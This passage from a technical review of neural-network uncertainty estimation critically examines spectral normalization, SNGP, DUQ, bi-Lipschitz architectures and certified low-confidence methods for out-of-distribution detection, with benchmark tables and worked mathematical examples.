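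The choice of uncertainty score could also have put SNGP at a disadvantage. The benchmark draws 100 sets of logits from SNGP's Gaussian process and measures how much the resulting predictions vary. With an entropy-based measure of this variation, SNGP's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.884. With a measure that counts only changes in the most likely class, the same networks scored 0.568, because that class was nearly always the same across samples. The credal wrapper similarly uses the same ten networks as the ensemble, but takes the lowest and highest probability they give each class instead of averaging their predictions. This alone raised the near OOD score on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.918.

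The active learning results vary even more. On CIFAR-10, DUQ averaged 82.4 percent accuracy over the rounds of labelling, against 84.3 percent for the ensemble and 79.4 percent for an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples. On a 26-class dataset of capital-letter measurements, DUQ averaged only 20 percent and SNGP less than 30, while the ordinary network with random examples reached 93 percent. Failures this large suggest that training broke down, as it had for DUQ on CIFAR-100.

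There is little room to improve error ranking on undamaged images. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary network's on ImageNet.

These results are less favourable than the ratings in the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, which places DUQ, DUE and DDU in the top tier for OOD detection and rates SNGP as equal to a deep ensemble. The survey's ratings are qualitative, while the benchmark compares methods trained in one framework, so the benchmark is better evidence of how they perform with standard settings, but weaker evidence of how well they can perform when tuned. The benchmark also doesn't show how much the Lipschitz constraint helps, because it includes no unconstrained versions of SNGP or DDU.

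Gillis and Trappenberg also qualify the ensembles' lead, citing earlier work in which it narrowed once the individual networks were properly calibrated, and other work that recovered much of the benefit with fewer computing resources. The ImageNet results fit this, since temperature scaling alone raised the AUROC on far OOD images from 0.779 to 0.803, more than halfway to the ensemble's 0.820.

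## Uncertainty heads on pretrained transformers

Most of the networks so far were trained from scratch, so spectral normalization could shape their features throughout training. It is now common to start from a large transformer pretrained on general data, attach a new output stage (a head) and fine-tune the model for a specific task. The two experiments below constrain only the last layers and rely on pretraining to keep the features of different inputs apart.

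### Out-of-scope requests to a chatbot

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words. The task was to recognize what a chatbot user wants. The CLINC dataset has 150 training sentences for each of 150 services, plus 1,500 requests that match none of them. A chatbot should decline these out-of-scope requests instead of activating the wrong service.

The models trained only on in-scope requests. The table shows averages over ten runs. Accuracy covers only in-scope requests, while ECE covers both in-scope and out-of-scope requests. The ensemble uses ten networks, and dropout uses ten repeated predictions.

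| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUPR | Milliseconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 0.757 | 10.4 |
| Normalization only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 | 0.733 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 0.831 | 18.9 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 0.880 | 17.4 |
| Dropout | 96.1% | 0.021 | 0.938 | 0.799 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 0.862 | 84.5 |

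SNGP raises the AUROC to 0.969, from 0.897 for the softmax network. It matches the ensemble at detection in a fifth of the time, though the ensemble is more accurate.

Normalization on its own has no clear benefit. It raises the AUROC by 0.025, with a spread between runs of 0.02, but lowers the AUPR and reduces accuracy by 1.1 points. It improves every measure when added to the Gaussian process, and the ECE falls from 0.075 to 0.014.

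The calibration result may be out of date. Liu and colleagues reran the image experiments for their 2022 paper but apparently not the language experiment, since the paper repeats these figures to the last digit. Most of the benefit of normalization disappeared when they reran the image experiments, possibly because the kernel now had an adjustable amplitude. Rerunning the language experiment could have the same effect.

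The training schedules may also have differed. SNGP trained for 40 passes through the data, while the paper gives 150 passes and twice the step size for "the original BERT model". If the softmax network used the longer schedule, its features could have drifted further from their pretrained state, and some of SNGP's advantage may come from its shorter training.

### One normalized layer

When Liu and colleagues applied SNGP to BERT, they spectrally normalized only the pooler, a single dense layer between the transformer and the output, with a limit of 0.95, according to the appendix of their 2020 paper. Gillis and Trappenberg's description of SNGP as applying spectral normalization throughout the backbone, the network below the output layer, is therefore incorrect for BERT. Liu and colleagues left the transformer layers alone because they considered pretrained BERT "already competent in preserving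 input distance" and thought that more regularization might do harm. They don't report measuring how well BERT preserves distances.

The theorem about residual blocks does not apply to the pooler, which has no shortcut connection. A dense layer can have a spectral norm of 0.95 and still multiply some directions by zero. The features then go through layer normalization, which subtracts each feature vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) get the same output. Neither step has a positive lower Lipschitz bound, so a bi-Lipschitz guarantee can't explain the improvement in the table.

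An upper limit on the pooler's weights could still help to keep the representations of different sentences from collapsing together. BERT's pooler ends with the tanh function, which flattens out towards 1 for large inputs. Inputs of 3 and 6 give outputs that differ by only 0.005. With weights six times smaller, the inputs would be 0.5 and 1, and the outputs would differ by 0.30. The experiments do not test this explanation.

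Pretraining plausibly preserves useful distances. To fill in missing words, a network has to represent much of a sentence's content, including details that don't matter for the later task. Pearce and colleagues' finding that a pretrained image network showed almost no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features also supports this. But fine-tuning uses only the service labels, so it doesn't reward the network for keeping the other details. The softmax network in the table started from the same pretrained BERT, so pretraining alone did not give the best detection.

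### Choosing a distance between sentences

Claiming that BERT preserves distances requires defining a distance between sentences. One option is edit distance, the number of word changes needed to turn one sentence into another, but it is a poor guide to meaning. "Freeze my account" and "Close my account" differ by one word but are requests for different services, while "Is my flight on time?" and "Has my plane been delayed?" share almost no words but are requests for the same information.

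Euclidean distance between BERT's input vectors has a similar problem. Each vector depends on both a token (a word or part of a word) and its position. Adding "please" to the start of a request moves every later token by one place, which changes nearly every vector, much as shifting a photograph changes nearly every pixel.

Liu and colleagues prefer semantic similarity to edit distance, but spectral normalization limits the size of the weights without using semantic similarity. As with images, no such limit can ensure that two inputs with the same meaning get the same features.

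Measuring semantic distance with another trained network that turns sentences into vectors risks circularity. If distance were measured between BERT's own features, BERT would preserve it perfectly by definition, even if it mapped an out-of-scope request to the same features as a training sentence.

For text, the bi-Lipschitz condition by itself also rules out almost nothing. The experiment limited sentences to 32 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many possible inputs. Any function that gives different inputs different features is then bi-Lipschitz under every distance, because L₁ and L₂ can be the smallest and largest of finitely many positive ratios. The condition is therefore informative only if it limits how far apart L₁ and L₂ are, and their values depend on the chosen distance.

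Even a good general measure of meaning might not suit the chatbot. A question about a bank's share price may be close in meaning to one about a bank balance, but only the second may be in scope. The chatbot needs a distance that reflects which differences matter for its 150 services, and the training sentences only partly specify those differences.

### Why normalizing the weights does not bound attention

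If we accept Euclidean distance between token vectors as the metric, limiting spectral norms would bound the Lipschitz constants of a transformer's dense layers but not those of its attention layers. This is because self-attention computes, for each token, a weighted average over all tokens, with weights that depend on dot products between them.

In the simplest case, there are two tokens with one number each, x₁ and x₂, and every weight matrix is just the number 1. The output for the first token is

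y₁ = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, where w = 1/(1 + exp(−x₁(x₁ − x₂))).

At x₁ = 0, both tokens get a weight of 1/2, and the slope of y₁ with respect to x₁ is

1/2 + x₂²/4.

The slope is 25.5 for x₂ = 10 and about 2,500 for x₂ = 100. It has no upper limit even though every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

If the token vectors are bounded in size, as layer normalization roughly ensures, the Lipschitz constant is finite. But the lower bound for residual blocks requires a constant below 1, and in this example the slope exceeds 1 when x₂ is above about 1.4.

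Attention can also erase differences by averaging. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) examines GPT-2 on chapters of *War and Peace* and finds that attention can separate only about 6 percent of a text's tokens before it behaves as if its weights were uniform. With uniform weights, the output is a plain average, which can be the same for different texts. This is only indirect evidence about collapse, because the finding concerns tokens within one text, and residual connections also pass on each token's own vector.

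BERT's classifier also reduces the dimension. It uses only the final vector of one special token, which has 768 dimensions, while a 32-token input has 24,576. Smith and colleagues' topological argument therefore rules out a bi-Lipschitz map on the continuous space of token vectors, but not on the finite set of actual sentences.

### A Lipschitz-bounded head for vision transformers

Vision transformers face the same problem with attention. Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, leave the pretrained backbone unconstrained and put the constraint in a new head. Their model, LipB-ViT, replaces the output layer of a small vision transformer with two dense layers that have random weights:

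o = W₂ · ReLU(W₁z).

Here z contains the backbone's features and o contains the logits. Each weight has a normal distribution with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training minimizes the classification loss plus a small penalty for moving these distributions away from a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. At test time, the model draws 50 sets of weights. The mean probability of the predicted class across these draws is the model's confidence, and the standard deviation is its uncertainty.

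Spectral normalization divides all the means and standard deviations in a layer by the same estimated norm. This makes the head only approximately 1-Lipschitz, because a normal distribution has no upper limit at any scale. For example, if a layer has a single weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, half of the samples exceed 1. Schäfer and colleagues nevertheless describe the normalization as a hard bound on the whole distribution of weights. Dividing each sample by its own norm would enforce the limit, but they reject this, partly because the weights would no longer be normally distributed.

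They also say that the uncertainty follows the distance from the training data. The formula gives little reason to expect this. With a single random layer, the variance of a logit is

Σ_j σ_j² z_j²,

which depends on the size of the features and not directly on where the training examples lie. Training may leave a larger σ for features that were always small in the training data, so an unusually large value of such a feature can raise the variance. But an input in a gap between two groups of training examples need not have a higher variance than the examples themselves.

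The head has no constant offsets, so if z is zero, every sample gives equal probabilities to all classes. The confidence is then as low as possible, but so is the uncertainty, because the 50 predictions are identical. The layer normalization at the end of a standard vision transformer should prevent this extreme case.

### Results with and without the bound

The head is designed mainly for training data with wrong labels. The experiments used four datasets: brain scans, microscope images of bowel tissue, and photographs of defects in magnetic tiles and in steel. Each has 4 to 8 classes and 1,069 to 5,712 training images. The researchers swapped up to 15 percent of the labels, either at random or between similar-looking images from different classes, and trained each model five times.

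A Bayesian head without normalization served as a comparison. The first two rows of the table give accuracy when the swaps are between similar images. The last two give the share of estimates that were within 2 percentage points of the truth when the model's uncertainty or its confidence was used to estimate what fraction of a dataset's labels are wrong.

| Measure | Standard head | Bayesian head | Normalized, 1 power iteration | Normalized, 5 power iterations |
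|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no swapped labels | 98.5% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy, 15% swapped | 90.5% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| Estimate from uncertainty | – | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Estimate from confidence | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

With 15 percent of the labels swapped, normalization raises accuracy by about half a point, but the standard deviation is about 3 points. Normalization improves the estimates from confidence but worsens those from uncertainty. Both kinds of estimate are worse with five power iterations than with one, even though more iterations should enforce the limit more precisely.

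The uncertainty was also weak at finding individual wrong labels. For swaps between similar images, its AUROC was 0.84. A simple check of whether an image's label agrees with those of its ten nearest neighbours, using features from an unconstrained, pretrained ResNet-50, reached 0.92. Combining the two scores gave 0.94.

The researchers also added noise, blur and adversarial changes to the test images. The standard vision transformer lost the least accuracy, about 18 percent, while the Bayesian heads lost about 27 percent under noise and blur. Normalization made almost no difference to accuracy or confidence, but it made the uncertainty vary much less between training runs and datasets. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar drop in variation between runs when they normalized their extractor. This consistency is useful for applying the same uncertainty threshold to several models, but it doesn't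 make the uncertainty more informative. The experiments didn't include images from a different source, so they don't show whether the head can detect OOD inputs.

Even a backbone that preserves distances might not help this kind of head much. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* measures the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and the extra error caused by limited data. Spectral normalization made ensembles and dropout networks preserve distances better but changed this correlation by only 0.00 to −0.03. These methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement between networks or between random versions of one network, much as LipB-ViT does from disagreement between samples of its weights. Distance-preserving features are more useful to a head that measures distance directly, such as a Gaussian process.

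### From a bound on the head to the input

Let h be the backbone and g a head with a Lipschitz constant of 1. For any two inputs,

‖g(h(x)) − g(h(x′))‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

The right-hand side is a distance between features. To bound it by a distance between inputs, we would need a Lipschitz constant for the backbone. If the backbone stretches a small change in an image by a factor of 1,000, the whole model may too.

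If features collapse, a smooth head guarantees overconfidence. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz two-class head gives a training example logits of 5 and 0, for a confidence of 99.3 percent, and the backbone places an unfamiliar input 0.1 units away from that example. The gap between the logits can shrink by at most 0.1·√2, or 0.14, so the confidence on the unfamiliar input is at least 99.2 percent. An unconstrained head could in principle still tell the two apart. A Gaussian process on collapsed features has the same problem as the smooth head.

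The bound limits confidence only when the feature vector is short. Without offsets, the gap between two logits is at most √2 times the length of z, so at a length of 1 the confidence can't exceed 80 percent. However, a small vision transformer has 384 features, and layer normalization gives the feature vector a length of about 20 before any learned rescaling. At that length, the limit is practically 100 percent.

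Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce only the upper bound on the head. For the lower bound, they rely on the backbone, which they say is "assumed to be non-collapsing due to pre-training", but they don't test this assumption. One could test it with the measure of distance preservation from *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, a rank correlation over the closest 25 percent of input pairs, though pixel distance is an imperfect measure of similarity. For BERT, one would first have to choose a distance between sentences.

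## Networks with both bounds built in

Schäfer and colleagues assumed that their pretrained backbone would not collapse distances. Some other architectures don't need this assumption because they satisfy both a lower and an upper bound for any weights. Softer methods add a penalty to the training loss when a network violates the bounds.

### Invertible residual networks

*Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) showed how to make a standard residual network invertible, so that its input can be recovered exactly from its features. Every block in these networks outputs as many numbers as it receives, and every correction g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. The networks therefore meet the conditions of the residual-block theorem that SNGP relies on.

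Fixed-point iteration recovers x from y = x + g(x) by starting with y as a guess and repeatedly replacing the guess with y − g(guess). Each round multiplies the error by at most c, so reducing it a hundredfold takes at most 7 rounds for c = 0.5 and 44 for c = 0.9. An OOD detector never has to compute the inverse, but it benefits from the inverse existing, because no two inputs can then have the same features.

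The lower bound shrinks with every block, so different inputs can still have almost the same features. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) cites earlier evidence that rounding errors can grow large enough to make common invertible networks impossible to invert in practice.

Keeping the dimension constant takes memory. An invertible network can reduce an image's resolution only by moving pixel values into extra channels, so a CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers can become 8 × 8 × 48 but always has 3,072 numbers. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a linear output layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need about 150 million weights, compared with 2 million for a ResNet-50.

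Networks with both bounds built in seem to lose little accuracy on small images. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks* (2020), invertible residual networks classified MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 about as well as ordinary ones. The closest evidence on uncertainty comes from van Amersfoort and colleagues, who tried a reversible feature extractor in DUQ and found that it worked on two moons but not on larger datasets.

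### Both bounds from a convex function

An invertible residual network has separate bounds for each block. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, instead set the bounds for a whole network with two numbers, α and β. The lower bound is α and the upper bound is α + β.

Their construction starts with a neural network G that takes a vector y and outputs a single number. G has to be convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Each layer computes

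z_{i+1} = g_i(A_i z_i + B_i y + b_i),

where the weights in A_i are never negative and the activation function g_i is convex and never decreases. These rules preserve convexity from layer to layer. The weights in B_i can have either sign, because they multiply y directly.

To compute the features of an input x, the network takes these steps:

1. Add a quadratic term to G, which gives F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2β).
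2. Find the vector y that maximizes ⟨y, x⟩ − F(y), where ⟨y, x⟩ is the dot product.
3. Output f(x) = y + αx.

The second step uses duality. The maximum value, as a function of x, is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of F, and the maximizing y is the gradient of that transform.

To see why the bounds hold, note that the gradient of the expression in step 2 is zero at the maximum, so x = ∇G(y) + y/β. Take a second input x′ with solution y′, subtract the two equations and take the dot product with y − y′:

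⟨x − x′, y − y′⟩ = ⟨∇G(y) − ∇G(y′), y − y′⟩ + ‖y − y′‖²/β.

The first term on the right is never negative, because G is convex. The left-hand side is therefore at least ‖y − y′‖²/β, so y can move at most β times as far as x. The left-hand side is also never negative, so y never moves against x. Adding αx therefore guarantees that f(x) moves at least α times as far as x.

In one dimension, let G(y) = ay²/2 with a ≥ 0. The slope of f is then α + 1/(a + 1/β). With α = 2 and β = 4, it is 6 for a = 0, 2.8 for a = 1 and close to 2 for very large a. Training can change a, but the slope stays between 2 and 6.

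The proof covers every pair of inputs, whether or not they resemble the training data, but the network can represent only gradients of convex functions. For example, no single network of this type can rotate the plane by 90 degrees, even though that rotation preserves every distance. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi prove that the networks can approximate any such gradient that satisfies the two bounds, and they suggest chaining several networks to represent other functions.

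### Approximate solutions and computing cost

Gradient descent finds y only approximately. If the error in y is at most ε for each of two inputs at distance δ, the lower bound for that pair falls from α to α − 2ε/δ. In one experiment, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi stopped the search once the gradient's norm was below 0.001, which implies an error of at most 0.001·β. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, the lower bound is 0.199 for inputs one unit apart, but it disappears for inputs less than 0.004 apart. This weakening hardly matters for OOD detection, where the pairs of interest are far apart.

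The choice of search method matters more. Gradient descent and Newton's method kept the measured constants close to their intended values, but Adam and RMSprop did not, especially for the lower bound.

Each input requires its own search, and training also requires calculating how the solution changes with the weights. A formula based on the second derivatives of F does this without tracking every step of the search, which reduces computation about tenfold and memory about a hundredfold. One training iteration on inputs the size of CIFAR images still takes about ten times the resources of an ordinary network.

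A variant that needs less computation constrains only chosen inputs. In the DUQ paper's example, it could require sensitivity to a medical measurement but not to the temperature on a distant planet.

### Replacing DUQ's gradient penalty

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi tested their network as the feature extractor in DUQ, without the gradient penalty. On the two moons dataset, with α = 2 and β = 4, its region of high certainty fitted the crescents more closely than the original DUQ's did. They chose the constants by taking the largest α among the most accurate settings, which requires no OOD data.

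Accuracy was sensitive to the constants. With α = 2, it was 99.5 percent at β = 4 but 52 percent, close to guessing, at β = 5. Since raising β only enlarges the set of functions the network can represent, training must have failed to find a good one. With α = 5, accuracy was close to guessing for every β tested.

The image experiments used FashionMNIST for training, and MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters as OOD data. The results are averages over five runs.

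| Image size | Extractor in DUQ | Accuracy | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | Ordinary, with gradient penalty | 85.6% | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| 14 × 14 | Bi-Lipschitz design, α = 0.2 | 86.0% | 0.876 | 0.960 |
| 28 × 28 | Ordinary, with gradient penalty | 88.9% | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| 28 × 28 | Bi-Lipschitz design, α = 0 | 89.9% | 0.896 | 0.964 |

The new extractor detected letters much better at both sizes. For digits, its gains of 0.006 and 0.034 are smaller than the ordinary version's standard deviations of 0.040 and 0.035. The new extractor's results varied much less between runs.

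Only the experiment on small images had a guaranteed lower bound, and in it two of the new networks turned 196 pixels into 256 features. The full-size experiment set α to 0 and kept only 50 of 784 outputs, so by the dimension theorem it had no positive lower bound. But its AUROCs were at least as high as those on small images, which suggests that something other than the guarantee contributed to the gains.

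Even for the small images, the guarantee covers only the steps between max-pooling and the class matrix W_c. Max-pooling keeps the brightest pixel of each two-by-two block, so many different full-size images become the same small one. DUQ then multiplies the features by W_c, which the method leaves unconstrained. In this experiment W_c reduced the 256 features to 100 numbers for each class, fewer than the 196 pixels, so the map from the small image to the numbers that determine a class's score again has no positive lower bound. An unfamiliar image can therefore get the same score as a training example.

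The comparison also used small, fully connected networks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' convolutional DUQ was more accurate and had a higher AUROC on digits (0.955) than any network in the table. The new extractor therefore improved on a version of DUQ weaker than the best published one.

For CIFAR-10, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi put a convolutional version of their network in front of an ordinary DUQ. The AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.83 to 0.89, with almost no change in accuracy, but the original DUQ paper reports 0.927 for DUQ alone. The bi-Lipschitz part only preprocesses the image, so the ordinary network after it can still cause feature collapse.

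### BiLipNet

Wang and colleagues also guarantee both bounds, but their network, BiLipNet, computes its features directly instead of searching for them. It alternates two kinds of layer. Orthogonal layers rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance. The other layers have the form μx + H(x), where H is a small neural network. With one hidden layer in H and no constant on the output, they compute

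μx + UᵀΛσ(Ux + b),

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers and σ is an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. The matrix of derivatives is μI + UᵀΛDU, where D contains the slopes. Because U appears on both sides, the second term can't have negative eigenvalues, so the layer never shrinks a distance by more than a factor of μ. To keep the upper bound at ν, the largest eigenvalue of UᵀΛU must be at most ν − μ.

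For deeper versions of H, the paper derives a similar matrix condition and a formula that turns any set of numbers into weights that satisfy it. Ordinary training therefore can't break the bounds and doesn't need to estimate a spectral norm. For deep, wide networks, the formula requires about 1.5 times as many parameters as spectral normalization. Like the other exact constructions, BiLipNet has equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

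As in residual networks, the layers' bounds multiply. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi argue that this layer-by-layer control leaves part of the permitted range unused. They tested this with a one-dimensional function that jumps by 1 at zero. A network should use the steepest slope it is allowed to fit the jump. The table shows the steepest slope each network reached, as a share of its limit.

| Network | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 50 |
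|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 80% | 69% | 33% |
| BiLipNet | 98% | 59% | 7% |
| Kinoshita and Toyoizumi | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues fitted a similar step with bounds of 0.1 and 10, and BiLipNet came much closer to the best possible fit than spectral normalization did. Their result probably differs from the table's because their spectrally normalized models had to satisfy both bounds, while the one in the table appears to have had only an upper limit. Fitting a step on a line tests flexibility and is weak evidence about OOD detection. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also tried BiLipNet as an extractor for DUQ but could not find settings that made it competitive.

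### Penalizing the smallest singular value

Exact bounds are hard to combine with standard image networks. Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, therefore use a penalty that applies to any architecture. If σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of a layer's weight matrix, they add

max(0, λ₁ − σ_min)² + max(0, σ_max − λ₂)²

to the loss for each layer. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 2, a layer with singular values from 0.1 to 3 gets a penalty of 0.16 + 1 = 1.16. An iterative method estimates the two values cheaply.

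The penalty doesn't guarantee either bound, because training can leave it above zero in exchange for a better fit. Even a penalty of zero doesn't rule out collapse when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. For example, a layer with weights (1, 0) keeps the first of two coordinates and discards the second. Its only singular value is 1, so it satisfies λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 exactly, but it maps (0, 0) and (0, 100) to the same output.

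The penalty is part of a neural process, a model that makes predictions by comparing an input with a set of labelled context examples. The model weights each context example by exp(−d/√n), where d is the distance between the example's feature vector and the input's, and n is the number of features. It then divides the weights by their sum, so they always add up to 1, however far the input is from the context data. With one feature and two context examples, distances of 0 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do distances of 100 and 101. This contradicts Venkataramanan and Denzler's statement that the weights approach zero far from the context data, which would make the model uncertain there.

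Uncertainty did rise on unfamiliar images, even though this formula doesn't explain it. After training on CIFAR-10, the model's average entropy was 0.21 on CIFAR-10 and 2.28 on SVHN, where a uniform prediction over ten classes would have 2.30. The researchers also compared several constraints in the same model, with CIFAR-100 as OOD data and a VGG-16 as the extractor:

| Constraint | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR |
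|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 0.042 | 0.879 |
| Two-sided gradient penalty | 90.9% | 0.032 | 0.889 |
| Orthogonal weights | 91.0% | 0.034 | 0.886 |
| Largest singular value only | 91.4% | 0.015 | 0.897 |
| Smallest and largest singular values | 92.0% | 0.011 | 0.906 |

An ordinary VGG-16 classifier had an AUPR of 0.810, so most of the improvement came from the neural process. Limiting the largest singular value added 0.018, and limiting the smallest as well added another 0.009. VGG-16 has no residual connections, so an upper limit alone can't give it a lower bound. The last two rows are therefore the most direct test here of adding a constraint against collapse, and they suggest that it helps slightly without reducing accuracy.

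The table's error margins make even this benefit uncertain. The paper reports accuracies and AUPRs in percent, with a spread of 0.01. For accuracy, 0.01 percentage points corresponds to one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which is implausibly little variation across ten training runs. If the spreads are fractions instead, 0.01 means one percentage point, which is more than the difference between the last two rows.

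The model also took 6.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary classifier. It was occasionally overconfident in one-dimensional regression, and Venkataramanan and Denzler attribute this to the approximate constraint.

### Distances along the data manifold

All these methods measure the straight-line distance between inputs. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder with Injectivity Guarantee* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead measures distance along the data manifold. If the data lie on a rolled-up sheet, two points on neighbouring turns may be close in space but far apart along the sheet.

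An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the code. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, to which the Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder adds two penalties:

- If two training points are far apart on the manifold, their codes must be far enough apart, but no further apart than the points themselves. This prevents distant parts of the sheet from overlapping in the code.
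- The singular values of the decoder's Jacobian must lie between 1/κ and κ, for a chosen κ of at least 1.

The constraint on singular values applies to the decoder because an encoder that reduces the dimension can't satisfy it over the whole input space.

Zhan and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible map between manifolds is bi-Lipschitz with constants 1/κ and κ exactly when its singular values stay between 1/κ and κ everywhere. They also prove that any compact k-dimensional manifold has a bi-Lipschitz map into at most 2k dimensions. For k = 10, that is at most 20 dimensions, while preserving distances exactly may require at least 55. However, the second result doesn't limit κ, so the distortion may be large. Neither result guarantees that training finds such a map, since the penalties are computed only on training data.

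The experiments tested robustness to uneven sampling. In one, the researchers rotated and scaled an image of the digit 3, which produces a ring-shaped manifold. They trained ten autoencoders, including their own, once on evenly spread rotations and once on rotations concentrated in two narrow ranges. Only theirs arranged the codes in concentric circles both times. This experiment changed how often each part of the manifold occurs but didn't test images from a different source. The main experiments didn't measure uncertainty or OOD detection.

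The proofs also don't apply to OOD inputs outside the manifold, because distance along the manifold is undefined for them. Reconstruction error could help detect these inputs. In the earlier example with training data along one axis, an encoder might keep only the first coordinate. The decoder would then return a point on the axis, so an input 10 units from the axis would have a reconstruction error of 10, which is the distance the encoder discarded.

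Computing distances along the manifold limits the size of the dataset the method can handle. The table of distances between all pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would need 2.5 billion entries. Zhan and colleagues suggest computing distances for only a subset on larger datasets.

### What a lower bound can guarantee

None of these experiments tests whether an exact lower bound improves detection over an approximate one. Such a test would require networks of the same design with and without the exact bound, and an output stage that preserves it. The evidence on approximate methods isn't encouraging, since the strictest spectral limits in Smith and colleagues' experiments lowered accuracy and the AUROC on CIFAR-100.

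We can, however, work out what an exact bound would guarantee. Suppose a detector measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest training features. Let every familiar test input lie within distance r of some training example, and every OOD input at least R from all of them. The feature distances are then at most L₂r for familiar inputs and at least L₁R for OOD inputs. Detection is guaranteed to be perfect if

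R/r > L₂/L₁.

For a single network with α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, the right-hand side is 3, so the OOD inputs must be more than three times as far from the training data as the familiar ones. For 12 residual blocks with c = 0.5, they must be about 530,000 times as far, which makes the guarantee useless. Tight bounds give a condition that some inputs could meet.

The guarantee also holds for inputs chosen to fool the network. It would rule out the worst collapsed pairs that Smith and colleagues found by search, in which large changes to an image barely changed its features.

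But L₂/L₁ is never below 1, so whenever the condition holds, R is larger than r and the distance between raw inputs already separates the two groups perfectly. The bounds alone therefore don't guarantee that the network detects anything a nearest-neighbour search on the pixels would miss. If photographs of unfamiliar objects are no further from the training images in pixel distance than new photographs of familiar objects, any advantage has to come from the features the network has learned.

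## Certified low confidence on out-of-distribution images

A guarantee can also apply directly to a classifier's confidence, without any lower bound on feature distances. Between 2019 and 2021, a group at the University of Tübingen published three methods with provable upper limits on confidence. Some of the limits hold far from the training data, and others for every image in a small neighbourhood of a given image. The work built on a proof that ordinary networks become overconfident far from their training data.

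### Why ReLU classifiers become certain far away

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that the confidence of a ReLU classifier approaches 100 percent in almost every direction. The argument has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions. Inside each region the logits are Vx + a, for a fixed matrix V and vector a.
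2. Multiply an input x by a growing number t. The path crosses each convex region in one unbroken stretch, so after finitely many crossings it stays in a single region.
3. In that region the logits are tVx + a. The gap between the top two classes grows in proportion to t, and softmax turns the growing gap into a confidence close to 1.

The proof requires that no two rows of V are identical, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this. Temperature scaling and a Lipschitz limit don't help, because they only make the gap between two classes' logits grow more slowly. If the gap grows by only 0.01 per unit of distance, it is still 10 at a distance of 1,000, which gives a confidence of 99.995 percent.

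In the radial basis function networks that Hein and colleagues analyse, by contrast, each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γd²), one for each training point, where d is the distance from the input to that point. Far from all the training data, every term is nearly zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the prediction is nearly uniform. A bi-Lipschitz extractor would extend this result to learned features, because its lower bound makes the distances between features grow without limit as the distances between inputs do.

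The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have a limited range. A more realistic danger for images is an attack that searches the neighbourhood of an OOD image for a version that gets high confidence. Hein and colleagues therefore proposed ACET, a training method that runs such an attack on noise images and penalizes the confidence it reaches. This lowers confidence in practice but does not guarantee low confidence, because the attack can miss the worst case.

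### Density models next to the classifier

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, obtained the first proofs of this kind by adding two density models to a classifier. One estimates how common an image x is among familiar images, p(x | in), and the other how common it is among OOD images, p(x | out). With M classes, the prediction is

p(y | x) = [ p(y | x, in)·p(x | in) + (λ/M)·p(x | out) ] / [ p(x | in) + λ·p(x | out) ].

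Here p(y | x, in) is the softmax output of an ordinary network, and λ is the assumed ratio of OOD images to familiar ones, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. Where the OOD density is much higher than the density of familiar images, every class gets a probability close to 1/M.

The bound follows from the fact that the network's own probability can't exceed 1. Let r be the ratio p(x | in) / (λ·p(x | out)). Then

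p(y | x) ≤ (1/M)·(1 + M·r)/(1 + r).

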